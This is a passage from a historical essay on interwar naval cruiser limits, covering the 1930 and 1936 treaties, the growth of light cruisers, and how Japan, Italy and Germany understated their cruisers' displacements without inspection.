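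The American delegation accepted eighteen ships on 4 February. A week later Britain proposed limiting 6-inch cruisers to between 6,000 and 7,000 tons, to prevent a new race in that class. Stimson refused any limit below 10,000 tons.

### The cruiser terms of 1930

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed on 22 April 1930, defined a cruiser for the first time, as a surface warship, other than a capital ship or aircraft carrier, of more than 1,850 tons or with a gun above 5.1 inches. It classed cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches as heavy and all others as light, whatever their displacement. A light cruiser could be as large as a heavy one, because the only limit on its size was still the 10,000 tons set in 1922, and within a few years navies were building light cruisers that big.

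The treaty set total limits for three navies in each sub-category, to take effect at the end of 1936. The last row of the table gives the tonnage of cruisers under twenty years old that each navy had in service in April 1930 (Hansard, 1930).

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, maximum number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers (tons) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
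| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers (tons) | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| In service, April 1930 (tons) | 90,500 | 327,111 | 166,815 |

Joseph Kenworthy, the MP who had questioned the need for treaty cruisers in 1924, pointed out that all three fleets could grow under this treaty of "limitation and reduction". Together they could grow by almost half, and the American fleet could more than triple. The First Lord, A. V. Alexander, called the comparison unfair because it ignored ships under construction and the programmes the treaty had cut short. Both were right, because although the totals were generous compared with the fleets of 1930, the United States gave up five authorised heavy cruisers and no navy could now exceed its quota.

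The totals were also close to figures the powers had already rejected. With destroyers included, they were 473,500 tons for the United States, 489,000 for Britain and 314,350 for Japan. Hughes had proposed 450,000, 450,000 and 270,000 in 1921, and the Anglo-Japanese plan of July 1927 had offered 500,000, 500,000 and 325,000. The main American gain over that plan was six more 8-inch ships.

A remnant of the yardstick survived in Article 18, which let the United States build 15,166 tons of light cruisers in place of each of its last three heavy cruisers. The figure seems to come from simple subtraction. If the United States exchanged all three ships, it would have fifteen heavy cruisers and almost exactly 339,000 tons of cruisers in total, the same as Britain. This let the negotiators produce equality without agreeing on what an 8-inch gun was worth. The figure implies that a ton of heavy cruiser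 was worth about one and a half tons of light cruiser, whereas Jones's gun values would have given only 10,417 tons for each 10,000-ton ship.

France and Italy stayed outside these totals. Italy demanded the same tonnage as France, which refused, citing its interests beyond the Mediterranean. In February the French also asked for ten heavy cruisers. They would have considered lower figures in return for a promise of help if they were attacked, but Britain would not give one. France and Italy signed the rest of the treaty, but not Part III, which contained the cruiser quotas. They could still build any number of cruisers up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Article 21 therefore let any of the three bound navies exceed its quota if it judged that construction by an outside power threatened its security, and the other two could then increase their quotas in proportion.

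### Japan's objections

Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers but was allowed only 60%, or 108,400 tons. This equaled the tonnage of the eight 10,000-ton and four 7,100-ton ships it had already built or planned, so it could add none before 1936. Senator Reed and Matsudaira Tsuneo, Japan's ambassador in London, reached a compromise on timing. The United States would complete fifteen heavy cruisers by 1935 and start the other three one at a time from 1933, completing none of them before 1936. Japan would have 72% of the tonnage of the first fifteen American ships. It also received 70% of the American tonnage in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines.

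Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief of the naval staff, told the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that the navy opposed the deal. His side objected that the 70% ratio in heavy cruisers was temporary. It would fall to 60% once the Americans finished their last ship, which they could do in 1938. The newspaper *Tokyo Nichi Nichi* compared the offer to a "beautiful gold lacquer lunch box containing gruel". Five American admirals later gave the Japanese claim some support by testifying that a 10:7 ratio would let the American fleet protect Hawaii without operating in Japanese waters.

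Hamaguchi accepted the treaty over the navy's opposition, with help from a minority of naval officers. One of them, Vice Minister Yamanashi Katsunoshin, argued that Japan could ask for a better ratio in 1936 and, until then, make up for the limit on numbers by enlarging its naval air force and improving each ship.

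## Light cruisers grow to 10,000 tons, 1930 to 1939

The London Treaty did not allow Japan another heavy cruiser before 1937, but it let Japan replace old light cruisers with new ones of up to 10,000 tons each. Most light cruisers of the time were much smaller. By the end of 1933, Japan, the United States and Britain had all begun or announced ships of 8,500 to 10,000 tons with at least twelve guns.

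### *Mogami*

Japan laid down *Mogami* in October 1931 and its sister ship *Mikuma* that December, and declared that each would displace 8,500 tons. For that weight the naval staff wanted fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, twelve torpedo tubes and a speed of 37 knots. The armour had to keep 8-inch shells out of the magazines and 6.1-inch shells out of the engine rooms. According to Navypedia, the staff also wanted to be able to swap the triple turrets quickly for twin 8-inch ones.

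All this would not fit into 8,500 tons. At the 46 pounds per horsepower typical of a cruiser, *Mogami*'s 152,000-horsepower machinery would have weighed about 3,100 tons, more than a third of the declared displacement. Navypedia puts the 1931 design at 9,500 tons, even though the designers had saved weight by welding the hull, using aluminium for the superstructure and leading the smoke from all the boilers into a single funnel. When British naval intelligence passed on the declared displacement in 1935, the Director of Naval Construction reportedly answered that the Japanese must be lying or building in cardboard.

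In March 1934, two days before *Mogami*'s launch, the new Japanese torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm because it was top-heavy. The navy then had to re-examine its other recent designs, including *Mogami*'s. On trials in 1935 *Mogami* displaced 11,169 tons, and firing its guns cracked welds in the hull. That September a typhoon caught the fleet on manoeuvres and tore the bows off two destroyers. Lippman, a writer for the Warfare History Network, recounts that *Mogami*'s hull warped so badly that the crew could not turn the turrets. The navy removed the guns and put the ship in dock.

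The yards strengthened the hull and added bulges along its sides for stability. *Mogami* now displaced about 11,200 tons and was 2 knots slower. Two more ships, *Suzuya* and *Kumano*, received similar corrections and entered service in October 1937. The navy redesigned the planned fifth and sixth ships as the *Tone* class, with eight 8-inch guns each.

Japan's treaty obligations expired at the end of 1936. From 1939 the yards replaced the triple turrets on all four *Mogamis* with twin 8-inch ones, and the old turrets went to the *Yamato*-class battleships. Each *Mogami* then had ten 8-inch guns and displaced more than 13,000 tons. With these four ships and the two *Tones*, Japan had eighteen heavy cruisers, as many as the 1930 treaty had allowed the United States and six more than it had allowed Japan.

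The false weight also helped Japan stay within its total limit of 100,450 tons for light cruisers. Six ships would have used 51,000 tons of that limit at 8,500 tons each, but 67,200 at 11,200 tons each. Before 1930, a navy that understated a cruiser's weight got a better ship, and from 1930 it also got tonnage for other ships.

### Fifteen 6-inch guns against eight 8-inch guns

A 6-inch gun fires faster than an 8-inch gun. It also weighs less, so a ship can carry more of them. If a barrel's weight, like a shell's, grows with the cube of the calibre, a 6-inch barrel weighs about 7 tons, compared with 17 tons for an 8-inch barrel. Fifteen 6-inch barrels would then weigh about 110 tons, less than eight 8-inch barrels.

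The table compares four classes of 6-inch cruiser with a treaty cruiser that has eight 8-inch guns. It assumes shells of the same shape and uses the 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article's estimate that a 6-inch gun fires two to three times as fast as an 8-inch gun.

| Class | 6-inch guns | Displacement (tons) | Shells per minute (treaty cruiser = 1) | Weight of shells per minute (treaty cruiser = 1) |
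|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Arethusa* (Britain) | 6 | 5,400 | 1.5–2.3 | 0.6–0.9 |
| *Leander* (Britain) | 8 | 7,250 | 2–3 | 0.8–1.3 |
| *Southampton* (Britain) | 12 | About 9,000 | 3–4.5 | 1.3–1.9 |
| *Brooklyn* (United States) | 15 | 10,000 | 3.8–5.6 | 1.6–2.4 |

On these figures, *Leander* roughly matched a treaty cruiser in weight of fire, and *Brooklyn* was well ahead. Firing more shells also gave gunners more chances to hit and let them correct their aim sooner.

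These figures don't measure penetration, in which the 8-inch shell was still superior. *Brooklyn* had 1,798 tons of armour, including a 5-inch belt and a 2-inch deck. According to History of War's *Brooklyn Class Cruisers*, its designers wanted it to resist 6-inch shells at 8,000 to 23,000 yards. The ship would have had an advantage over a treaty cruiser at medium range, at night or in poor visibility, and a smaller one at long range in clear weather.

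Japan went back to 8-inch guns as soon as it was free to, but Britain did not when it wanted bigger cruisers. Global Maritime History treats this as the British navy's preference. That is uncertain, because Britain already had all the heavy cruisers its quota allowed.

### The American ships

Congress authorised the *Brooklyn* class in 1933. The ships had five triple turrets arranged like *Mogami*'s. The US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command describes them as a response to the Japanese cruisers.

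The Japanese ships explain the American cruisers' number of guns better than their size. Captain Yarnell had suggested a 10,000-ton cruiser with twelve 6-inch guns almost two years before Japan laid down *Mogami*. According to a design history on the War Thunder Wiki, a video-game site and so a weak source, the U.S. Navy would have been satisfied with a balanced twelve-gun design if Japan had not announced fifteen guns on 8,500 tons. If that is right, the Americans added three guns to match a ship that could not be built at its published weight.

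The limit on total tonnage gave the United States little reason to build smaller ships. Its ten old *Omahas* took up about 70,000 of the 143,500 tons it was allowed in light cruisers. The remainder was enough for seven ships of 10,000 tons, and the navy wanted range more than it wanted a larger number of ships.

### Britain follows

Britain had tried to set an example by building smaller cruisers. The *Leander* class, begun in 1930, was smaller than any British 8-inch cruiser, and the *Arethusas* that followed were smaller still. In July 1932, at the League of Nations disarmament conference in Geneva, Britain proposed limiting future cruisers to 7,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns, but no agreement followed.

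By September 1933, the four 10,000-ton cruisers in a $238 million American building programme had alarmed London, according to a Washington report in Papers Past. Britain asked the United States to put off laying down any 6-inch cruiser larger than existing ones, at least until the powers had discussed new limits. The State Department replied that it "did not see its way clear" to change the programme, according to *Naval Dispute*, a Christian Science Monitor article reproduced in Papers Past. *Naval Dispute* called the large 6-inch ship an "ingenious project" of a navy that had given up its demand for more 8-inch cruisers.

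On 14 November the First Lord of the Admiralty, Sir Bolton Eyres Monsell, told the House of Commons that Britain would change its own plans (Hansard, 1933). Japan had laid down two cruisers with fifteen guns, was laying down two more and planned another two, and the Americans were about to build four. He said that every ship in the British programme for that year would be "definitely inferior" to these. But the 1930 treaty limited Britain's total tonnage, so Britain could build comparable ships only by cutting the number from four to three, which he accepted "with much regret".

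| 1933 programme | Ships | Total tons | 6-inch guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One *Leander*, three *Arethusas* | 23,450 | 26 |
| Revised | Two of a new type, one *Arethusa* | About 23,200 | 30 |

The new type became the *Southampton* class, also called the Town class, with twelve guns in four triple turrets. Wikipedia's *Town-class cruiser (1936)* gives an estimated cost of £2.1 million per ship, compared with £1.6 million for a *Leander*. *Kent*, the treaty cruiser of 1928, had cost almost the same as the new ships. Britain had turned to smaller cruisers to avoid that expense, though Monsell expected the revised programme as a whole to cost slightly less than the original because it had one fewer ship.

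Britain laid down the first two Town-class cruisers in the autumn of 1934. *Mogami* had not yet run its trials, and the United States did not lay down *Brooklyn* until the following March. As in 1924, each admiralty was planning against ships it knew only from announcements.

### What the total limit changed

Without the limit on total tonnage, Britain could have answered its rivals with four large cruisers instead of two large and one small. The limit also kept the new ships smaller than they might have been. Lambert (2020), in a review of *British Town Class Cruisers*, explains that the Admiralty held the first eight Towns to about 9,000 tons because it wanted as many cruisers as possible. Building all eight at 10,000 tons would have taken another 8,000 tons, enough for one and a half *Arethusas*. Only the last two Towns, *Belfast* and *Edinburgh*, used the full 10,000 tons, and Britain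 began both in December 1936, the last month in which the 1930 treaty's limits applied.

The tonnage limit also required Britain to scrap old cruisers. In February 1934 an MP asked whether the navy could keep some worn-out cruisers after it had replaced them, and Monsell answered that this would break the limit (Hansard, 1934). Two years later, the head of the American delegation in London reported in a telegram, *500.A15A5/646* (Davis, 1936), that Britain intended to scrap all cruiser tonnage above its 339,000-ton limit by the end of the year. It would keep three of the *Hawkins* class, whose size had matched the 1922 limit, by replacing their 7.5-inch guns with weapons smaller than 6 inches so that they would count as light cruisers.

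The limit on total tonnage restrained the size of the fleet, but it did not stop individual ships from growing, even in the navy that most needed large numbers. Part of the reason is that larger cruisers carried more guns for their tonnage. The three ships in Monsell's programme had four more guns than the original four, on slightly less tonnage. As the comparison of *York* with *Kent* had shown, a larger cruiser has proportionately more weight left for weapons. An *Arethusa* had 1.1 guns per thousand tons, a *Southampton* about 1.3 and a *Brooklyn* 1.5. Large ships were therefore a better use of the allowance unless a navy needed many ships to patrol many places.

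If Britain had built only 9,000-ton ships, its whole light-cruiser tonnage allowance would have covered 21, far short of the 35 in MacDonald's plan of 1929. Britain mixed large and small ships to avoid this. It accepted some loss of numbers because the Admiralty thought that a ship too weak for its likely opponents was a poor use of tonnage. Monsell said the government still hoped to lower the limit on each ship by agreement, since a navy that kept its ships small on its own would fall behind.

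### The 1936 treaty

The Washington and London limits were to end on 31 December 1936. Japan demanded equality with Britain and the United States, and walked out of a new London conference in January 1936 when they refused. On 25 March the United States, France and Britain, with Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India, signed a treaty to run until the end of 1942. Japan and Italy did not sign. The treaty's text is in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

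| | 1922 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New heavy cruisers | Up to 10,000 tons | Up to 10,000 tons, with a quota for three navies | None before 1943 |
| New light cruisers | Up to 10,000 tons | Up to 10,000 tons | Up to 8,000 tons before 1943 |
| Total cruiser tonnage | No limit | Limited for three navies | No limit |

This exchange was close to ideal for Britain. It no longer had to fit its cruisers into a fixed total, and its rivals among the signatories could no longer force it to build large ones. According to Waters, in *British Fiji Class Cruisers and their Derivatives*, the Admiralty was again aiming for seventy cruisers at the time. The Ashburton Guardian's *Smaller Cruisers* (1936) reported an expected saving of £300,000 on each new ship.

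The Americans agreed with some reluctance. In a telegram of early 1936, published as the Office of the Historian's *500.A15A5/639*, the General Board asked for wording that would not imply an end to the 10,000-ton cruiser. It wanted the pause to appear as a natural result of keeping to the 1930 treaty. It also wanted Britain to say, before the United States committed itself, how many cruisers and destroyers it meant to have. By then the seven *Brooklyns* had used up nearly all the American allowance for light cruisers, so a pause meant giving up fewer ships than it would have in 1933.

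The treaty also barred signatories until 1943 from laying down any capital ship of less than 17,500 tons or with main guns smaller than 10 inches. Together with the 8,000-ton rule, this stopped navies from beginning any gun-armed fighting ship between 8,000 and 17,500 tons, so they could not build an enlarged cruiser and call it a small battleship. Governments now also had to tell one another a new cruiser's displacement, dimensions, horsepower, speed and guns at least four months before laying it down.

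Several escape clauses weakened these rules. Article 6 let a government go back to building heavy or light cruisers of up to 10,000 tons if it judged that another power's cruisers materially affected its security. That power did not have to be a signatory or to have broken any rule; a large number of legal light cruisers was enough. The government had only to notify the other signatories and give its reasons, and they immediately gained the same right. Article 25 let signatories depart from the limits, including the cruiser limit, if an outside country built oversized battleships, carriers or submarines, but only after three months for consultation. Article 24 let a signatory at war suspend any or all of its obligations. The 8,000-ton limit would therefore last only as long as each government thought it safe, and Japan, whose ships had started the growth of light cruisers, was not bound by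 it.

### The *Fiji* class

Britain designed its next large class of 6-inch cruisers, the *Fijis*, around the 1936 treaty's 8,000-ton limit, according to Hobbs's review of *British Fiji Class Cruisers and Their Derivatives*. The first ones were laid down in the winter of 1937–38. They had twelve 6-inch guns in four triple turrets, as many as *Southampton* had on about 9,000 tons, so the designers had to save about 1,000 tons elsewhere in the ship.

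The class slightly exceeded the treaty limit. Waters puts the excess that the Admiralty allowed at 200 to 300 tons, and Royal Museums Greenwich (2025) describes the class as combining new design ideas with "a somewhat flexible approach to treaty restrictions". The crews had cramped quarters. When the navy wanted to add radar and more anti-aircraft guns during the war, it had to remove something for each addition. Hobbs writes that the navy eventually took one of the four turrets out of the early ships to keep them stable and make room, and that the last ships had to be a foot wider.

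As in the 1920s, the limit became the design weight, and designers packed as much as they could into it. But the 1922 limit had been well above the size of most cruisers then in service, while the 1936 limit was below the size of the latest ones. *Belfast* displaced about 10,000 tons and the *Fijis*, a year or so later, little more than 8,000. The limit made Britain's largest new cruisers smaller, although the Admiralty had wanted smaller ships anyway. Not every British cruiser was built up to the limit. The *Dido* class, begun in 1937, displaced about 5,500 tons and carried 5.25-inch guns that could fire at both ships and aircraft.

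## Ships that broke the limit

Britain let its *Fiji*-class cruisers exceed the 1936 limit by 200 or 300 tons. Japan and Italy had already built 8-inch cruisers more than 1,000 tons over the 1922 limit, and Germany's *Admiral Hipper*, completed in 1939, was about 4,000 tons over. Japan, Italy and Germany declared these ships at 10,000 tons or less.

| Class | Declared (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons) | Compared with 10,000 tons |
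|---|---|---|---|
| *Myōkō* (Japan) | 10,000 | 11,250–11,630 | 1,250–1,630 over |
| *Takao* (Japan) | 9,850 | 11,350 | 1,350 over |
| *Zara* (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,330–11,710 | 1,330–1,710 over |
| *Admiral Hipper* (Germany) | 10,000 | About 14,000 | About 4,000 over |
| *Kent* (Britain) | 9,750–9,870 | 9,750–9,870 | 130–250 under |
| *Pensacola* (United States) | 9,100 | 9,100 | 900 under |
| *Algérie* (France) | 10,000 | About 10,000 | At the limit |

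The weight given for *Admiral Hipper* is approximate. Its design displacement of 15,910 tons included some fuel, and its full load was 18,200 tons. If the design figure included half the fuel and reserve boiler water, as was usual in Germany, the standard displacement was about 13,600 tons. Published figures are slightly higher.

### Accident or intent

A cruiser could gain weight during construction, or its navy could calculate its weight without things that the treaty counted. A government could also report a false number.

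The *Myōkō* class first exceeded the limit by accident. According to the article *Myōkō-class cruiser*, the designers expected the ships to displace 11,850 metric tons on trials, with two-thirds of their fuel on board. They came out at 13,500 metric tons because the navy had demanded that the designers fit in as much as possible. *Mogami Class* (1942), a US Navy recognition sheet from the Division of Naval Intelligence, lists about 2,400 tons of oil for a later Japanese cruiser. If the *Myōkō* ships carried the same amount, their planned standard displacement was about 10,060 long tons, which would mean the designers aimed almost exactly at the limit and missed by about 1,600 tons.

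The excess, about 14%, was probably unplanned. American cruisers also missed their planned weights, with *Indianapolis* coming out about 10% heavier and *Salt Lake City* about 8% lighter. But Japan knew the true weight once *Nachi*, the first of the class to be finished, had run its trials, and it still made a false declaration. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, puts *Nachi* at about 11,250 tons standard and notes that Japan reported the design as complying with the treaty.

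The same ships also show how a navy could stretch the definition of standard displacement. They had 300-foot bulges along the hull to absorb torpedo and mine explosions. Weapons and Warfare says the navy meant to leave the bulges empty in peacetime and pack them with watertight steel tubes in wartime. But the treaty counted equipment "intended to be carried in war", so the tubes should have been included in the ships' standard displacement.

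Stretching the definition of standard displacement could not account for an excess of more than 1,000 tons. Naval Gazing points out that no ship was ever in the standard condition, fully stocked for war but without fuel. Navies had to calculate the figure, which left some room for argument about stores. But a full outfit of 150 shells for each of eight guns weighed only about 140 tons, so counting 100 shells per gun instead would have reduced the total by less than 50 tons.

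Japan has less excuse for the *Takao* class. It completed these four ships in 1932, more than three years after *Nachi*'s trials, and declared an even lower displacement for them than for the *Myōkō* class. Some of the excess weight may again have accumulated during building, but by then the navy knew its estimates were unreliable.

Italy probably planned to exceed the limit. Two shipbuilders produced the four *Zaras*, and even the lightest was more than 1,300 tons over. A shared mistake in the design calculations could explain the excess weight. However, the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island says that *Gorizia*, one of the four, had heavier armour than Italy had made public, and a mistake about weight would not explain why Italy understated the armour. The blog is a weak source for this, so the case against Italy is strong but not conclusive.

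Germany almost certainly knew that *Admiral Hipper* would break the limit. It had not signed the Washington Treaty, but it came under the naval limits through a June 1935 agreement with Britain, which held its fleet to 35% of the British one. It laid down *Admiral Hipper* the following month, so the design must have been well advanced when Germany signed, and that design was thousands of tons too heavy even without fuel. Naval Gazing (2019) notes that every German government had already broken the naval terms of the Treaty of Versailles to some extent.

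### Declarations without inspection

None of the interwar naval treaties created a body to check compliance. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had considered one. They relied on good faith. Starting with the 1930 treaty, governments had to report each new cruiser's displacement, dimensions and guns, and the 1936 treaty also required them to report their yearly building programmes. A government could submit false numbers, because no foreign officer had the right to measure its ships.

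Navies depended instead on their attachés, the officers they posted to embassies abroad. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, attachés rarely complained that they knew too little to judge compliance. The exception was the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate, where the Americans suspected secret fortifications and Japan let no naval observers in. American officers scorned inspection at first but gradually came to want it.

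Their confidence about ships was misplaced. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Atago Class* (1942), which covers the *Takao*-class ships *Atago* and *Takao*, still listed them at 9,850 tons ten months after Pearl Harbor. It also listed a waterline length of 650 feet, a beam of 62 feet 4 inches and a mean draught (the depth of hull below the water) of 16 feet 5 inches. A box with those dimensions would displace about 19,000 tons of seawater. A fast cruiser's slender hull fills roughly half the box, and 9,850 tons is 52% of 19,000. The false figure was hard to catch because it agreed with the listed dimensions.

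*Takao*'s listed draught was too small. A hull of its length and beam sinks about one foot for every 800 tons, so the undeclared 1,500 tons would have lowered the ship by just under 2 feet. But its draught also varied with the amount of fuel on board, and the maximum draught on the same sheet is more than 3 feet greater than the mean. An attaché who saw the ship floating 2 feet low would reasonably have attributed the difference to fuel.

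The number and size of the guns revealed little about a ship's true weight either. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Nachi Class* lists the *Myōkōs* at 10,000 tons with ten 8-inch guns, which was believable because *Pensacola* carried ten on 9,100 tons. The sheet also lists eight 21-inch torpedo tubes, although Japan had built the ships with twelve 24-inch tubes, and this underestimate made the weight look more plausible. *Mogami*'s fifteen guns on 8,500 tons, however, had looked impossible from the start, and its sheet gives that official figure beside an American estimate of 14,000 tons. Intelligence officers could recognize a large understatement, but an excess of 15% was small enough to be mistaken for clever design.

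To establish a ship's weight, a foreign navy needed to get it into a dockyard, where engineers could measure the hull and allow for the fuel on board. Britain got this chance by luck in August 1936, when aviation fuel exploded aboard *Gorizia* off Spain during the civil war and blew out part of its bow. The ship put into Gibraltar for emergency repairs. Last Stand on Zombie Island recounts that British dockyard workers and naval staff easily saw that it was far too heavy and quietly told their superiors. Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, never raised the matter with Rome.

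### Why governments did not protest

Eden had little to gain from a protest. The treaties set no penalty for an overweight ship. Under the traditional rule, as the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency describes it, a violation released the other signatories as soon as they detected it. Britain's only remedy for *Gorizia* was therefore to give up limits it wanted to keep. The Washington limits had four months left to run, and Italy had not signed the treaty that would replace them. Britain was also trying to repair relations with Italy after the war in Ethiopia. A complaint would also have been awkward because the extra armour Britain was adding to the *Kents* probably took them over 10,000 tons.

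The United States had a simpler reason not to complain about the *Myōkōs* and *Takaos* in the 1930s. Its diplomats had no basis for a complaint if its intelligence officers still accepted the ships' declared weights in 1942.

Some people in Britain did suspect Germany. *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (Maiolo, 1996), a study of Admiralty technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939, takes its title from that suspicion. But the Admiralty had wanted the 1935 agreement partly to get concrete information about German construction, and the two navies then exchanged such information regularly. An open accusation would have put that exchange at risk, even though the figures Britain received for *Admiral Hipper* were false.

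*Disarmament in Perspective* nevertheless concludes that the naval treaties "appear to have been honored by their signatories". The tonnages contradict this for three of the navies. The study also finds that treaties with elaborate inspection had more detected violations than those that relied on good faith. Its explanation is that defeated countries broke terms imposed by the victors, while countries mostly kept agreements they had negotiated. But Germany negotiated the 1935 agreement and broke it with its first heavy cruiser. A likelier explanation is that inspectors find violations. By the study's account, Allied control commissions and attachés measured Germany's illegal rearmament on land with remarkable accuracy. Nobody did the same for cruisers, so the low count of detected violations is a poor guide to how many there were.

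### What the extra tons bought

*Zara* seems to have gained the most armour from exceeding the treaty limit. If its belt and armoured deck covered the same areas as in the earlier estimate for *Kent*, they weighed about 1,700 tons together. The heaviest ship of the class exceeded the limit by about the same amount, so the excess would account for all of that armour.

*Zara* compares less well with France's *Algérie*, which had the same number of guns, similar deck armour and torpedo tubes that *Zara* lacked, all at the legal weight. *Zara*'s belt was 1.6 inches thicker, which added about 210 tons, and its engines had 12,000 more horsepower, which added about 250 tons and gave it one extra knot. These account for only about a third of *Zara*'s excess weight. Some of the rest went into turret armour, and some made up for the weight that *Algérie* saved with its welded hull and compact boilers.

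*Myōkō* gave Japan a combination of guns, armour and speed that no navy achieved legally. Removing both the belt and the armoured deck would still have left the ship a few hundred tons over the 10,000-ton limit. To meet it, the designers could instead have cut the engine power by more than half. Breaking the limit let Japan avoid the choice between speed and protection that other navies faced. The extra weight also had drawbacks, since a ship that floats too deep loses speed and has part of its belt underwater, where it is less useful.

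Even so, cheating accounted for only part of *Myōkō*'s advantage over its American rivals. *Myōkō* was between 2,150 and 2,530 tons heavier than *Pensacola*, which also had ten guns. About two-fifths of that difference arose because the US Navy, out of caution, built *Pensacola* 900 tons under the limit.

*Admiral Hipper* is the best evidence that extra tonnage did not guarantee a stronger ship. It had eight 8-inch guns, a belt of about 3 inches, a deck no thicker than 2 inches and a designed speed of 32 knots. The American *New Orleans*, which kept to the treaty limit, had one more gun, thicker armour and a slightly higher designed speed, on about 4,000 fewer tons. *Admiral Hipper* did have a powerful anti-aircraft battery of twelve 4.1-inch guns, and twelve torpedo tubes where *New Orleans* had none. It needed 132,000 horsepower to reach 32 knots, compared with *Zara*'s 95,000.

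Design choices within the treaty limits made more difference to how these cruisers compared than cheating did. Weapons and Warfare describes the two *Duquesnes* as "virtually unprotected", and the gap in protection between them and *Algérie* is bigger than the gap between *Algérie* and *Zara*. Cheating mattered most in the Japanese ships, where it added both speed and armour.

As with the *Mogamis*, false weights let navies have more ships than their quotas allowed. Japan's twelve heavy cruisers exactly filled its 1930 quota at their declared weights. The undeclared weight of the eight largest alone would have put Japan 10,000 to 12,000 tons over, more than another cruiser's weight. Germany gained even more. It was allowed 35 per cent of Britain's heavy-cruiser tonnage, or about 51,400 tons. That was enough for the five ships of the *Admiral Hipper* class that it planned if each weighed 10,000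 tons, but only three at their true weight of 14,000 tons.

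## What navies built after the limits ended, and whether the limit caused the race

Cruisers should have shrunk after the 10,000-ton limit ended if it had pushed navies into building bigger ones than they wanted, and grown if it had been holding navies back. Japan was free of treaty limits from January 1937, and Britain formally denounced the naval treaties in September 1939, when war with Germany began. The United States then built larger cruisers, while Britain kept to smaller ones. Japan and Germany planned some ships far above the old limit and others well below it.

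### The American ships

American designers started on new cruisers within weeks of Britain's announcement. The Naval Historical Center's *Bureau of Ships' "Spring Styles" Book # 3 (1939-1944)* includes an October 1939 sketch of a 10,000-ton ship that became the *Cleveland* class of light cruisers, and a 2 November sketch of a 12,000-ton ship that became the *Baltimore* class of heavy cruisers. Shipscribe's *Proposed 12000 Ton Cruiser (Modified "Wichita")* lists the second design with nine 8-inch guns, twelve 5-inch guns and a speed of 33.5 knots. Both types gained weight before completion, with *Baltimore* reaching 13,600 tons and the *Cleveland*-class ship *Birmingham* about 11,700.

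*Baltimore* was 3,600 tons heavier than *New Orleans*, a treaty cruiser of the early 1930s, but had no more 8-inch guns and was only slightly faster. Its more powerful engines account for only about 270 of the extra tons, at 46 pounds per horsepower. The belt was up to 6 inches thick instead of 5, and the deck was slightly thicker. For use against aircraft, *Baltimore* had twelve 5-inch guns, where *New Orleans* had eight, and 48 guns of 40 millimetres. So the treaty had kept American designers from adding armour and anti-aircraft guns, but probably not from fitting heavier main guns, since they stayed at 8 inches when they could have gone to 9 or 10. However, the navy by then had factories and ammunition for the 8-inch gun, which was also a reason to keep it.

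The designers drew even larger cruisers, one of 17,000 tons with twelve 8-inch guns in September 1940 and a 35-knot ship of 20,000 tons in March 1941, but the navy built neither. It did build the *Des Moines* class, which they were drawing in late 1943, with nine self-loading 8-inch guns. These ships displaced about 17,250 tons, according to Scott Kenny, who started an online forum discussion about how cruisers would have developed without the treaties. Kenny attributes their size to the automatic guns. If he is right, the end of the limit permitted this growth but did not cause it.

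The navy was still interested in small cruisers. In November 1939 its designers drew a 7,500-ton ship with twelve 5-inch guns that could fire at ships or aircraft, and they returned to the idea several times up to 1944. The navy also still cared about how many cruisers it had. It completed seventeen *Baltimores*, counting three of a modified design, but gave the *Clevelands* priority because it could finish more of them sooner. A *Baltimore* cost about $40 million, compared with the $15 million that Thomas Butler had estimated for a treaty cruiser in 1924. Congress had refused to pay for five 10,000-ton ships in 1921 and would very probably not have paid for *Baltimores* then.

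### The cruiser-killers

The treaties had also left a gap between cruisers and battleships. Naval Gazing's *The Alaska Class Part 1* (2020) explains that navies had long liked the idea of a "cruiser-killer", cheaper than a battleship but able to hunt down treaty cruisers. But such a ship would have counted against their battleship allowance, and none would give up full-size battleships to get one. The 1936 treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage, and the US Navy began discussing such a ship in 1938.

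The first sketches for the US Navy's *Alaska* class were for ships of 22,000 to 24,000 tons. In 1940 the designers compared versions ranging from 15,750 tons, with twelve 8-inch guns, to 38,700 tons, with twelve 12-inch guns. Congress authorised six ships that July. The National WWII Museum's *Not Really a Cruiser, Not Really a Battleship, but Never a Battlecruiser* puts the finished ships at 29,771 tons, with nine 12-inch guns. The navy wanted them partly because of German raiders and partly because of rumours about new Japanese battlecruisers. Japan had not begun any, but it was planning two ships of about 31,400 tons with nine 12.2-inch guns.

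After the treaty limits ended, the US Navy built cruisers of two very different sizes. History of War's *Alaska Class Cruisers* mentions that the class has been described as the logical last step in heavy-cruiser design once the limits had gone. It objects that the description fits the *Baltimores* just as well, though they had only half the loaded displacement.

The US Navy planned the *Alaska* class against foreign ships it had not seen, as admiralties had done in the 1920s. This time no treaty set a size to aim for, and the ships were three times as heavy as a treaty cruiser. Rivalry could therefore drive up the size of cruisers even without a treaty limit. Some American officers had feared that the new type would make every heavy cruiser obsolete and start another race. The need for other ships prevented that race. In May 1942 the navy cut the class to three to free resources for carriers,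 escorts and landing craft, and it completed only two. Japan never laid down its own version.

### Britain, Japan and Germany

The table gives the main cruisers that the four navies built or planned once they were free of the limits.

| Navy | Class | Standard displacement (tons) | Main guns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | *Cleveland* | About 11,700 | Twelve 6-inch | Built in large numbers |
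| United States | *Baltimore* | 13,600 | Nine 8-inch | 17 completed, with the modified ships |
| United States | *Des Moines* | About 17,250 | Nine 8-inch | Three completed after the war |
| United States | *Alaska* | 29,771 | Nine 12-inch | Two of six completed |
| Britain | Later *Fijis* and their successors | 8,500–8,900 | Nine or twelve 6-inch | Built throughout the war |
| Japan | *Agano* | About 6,650 | Six 6-inch | Four completed |
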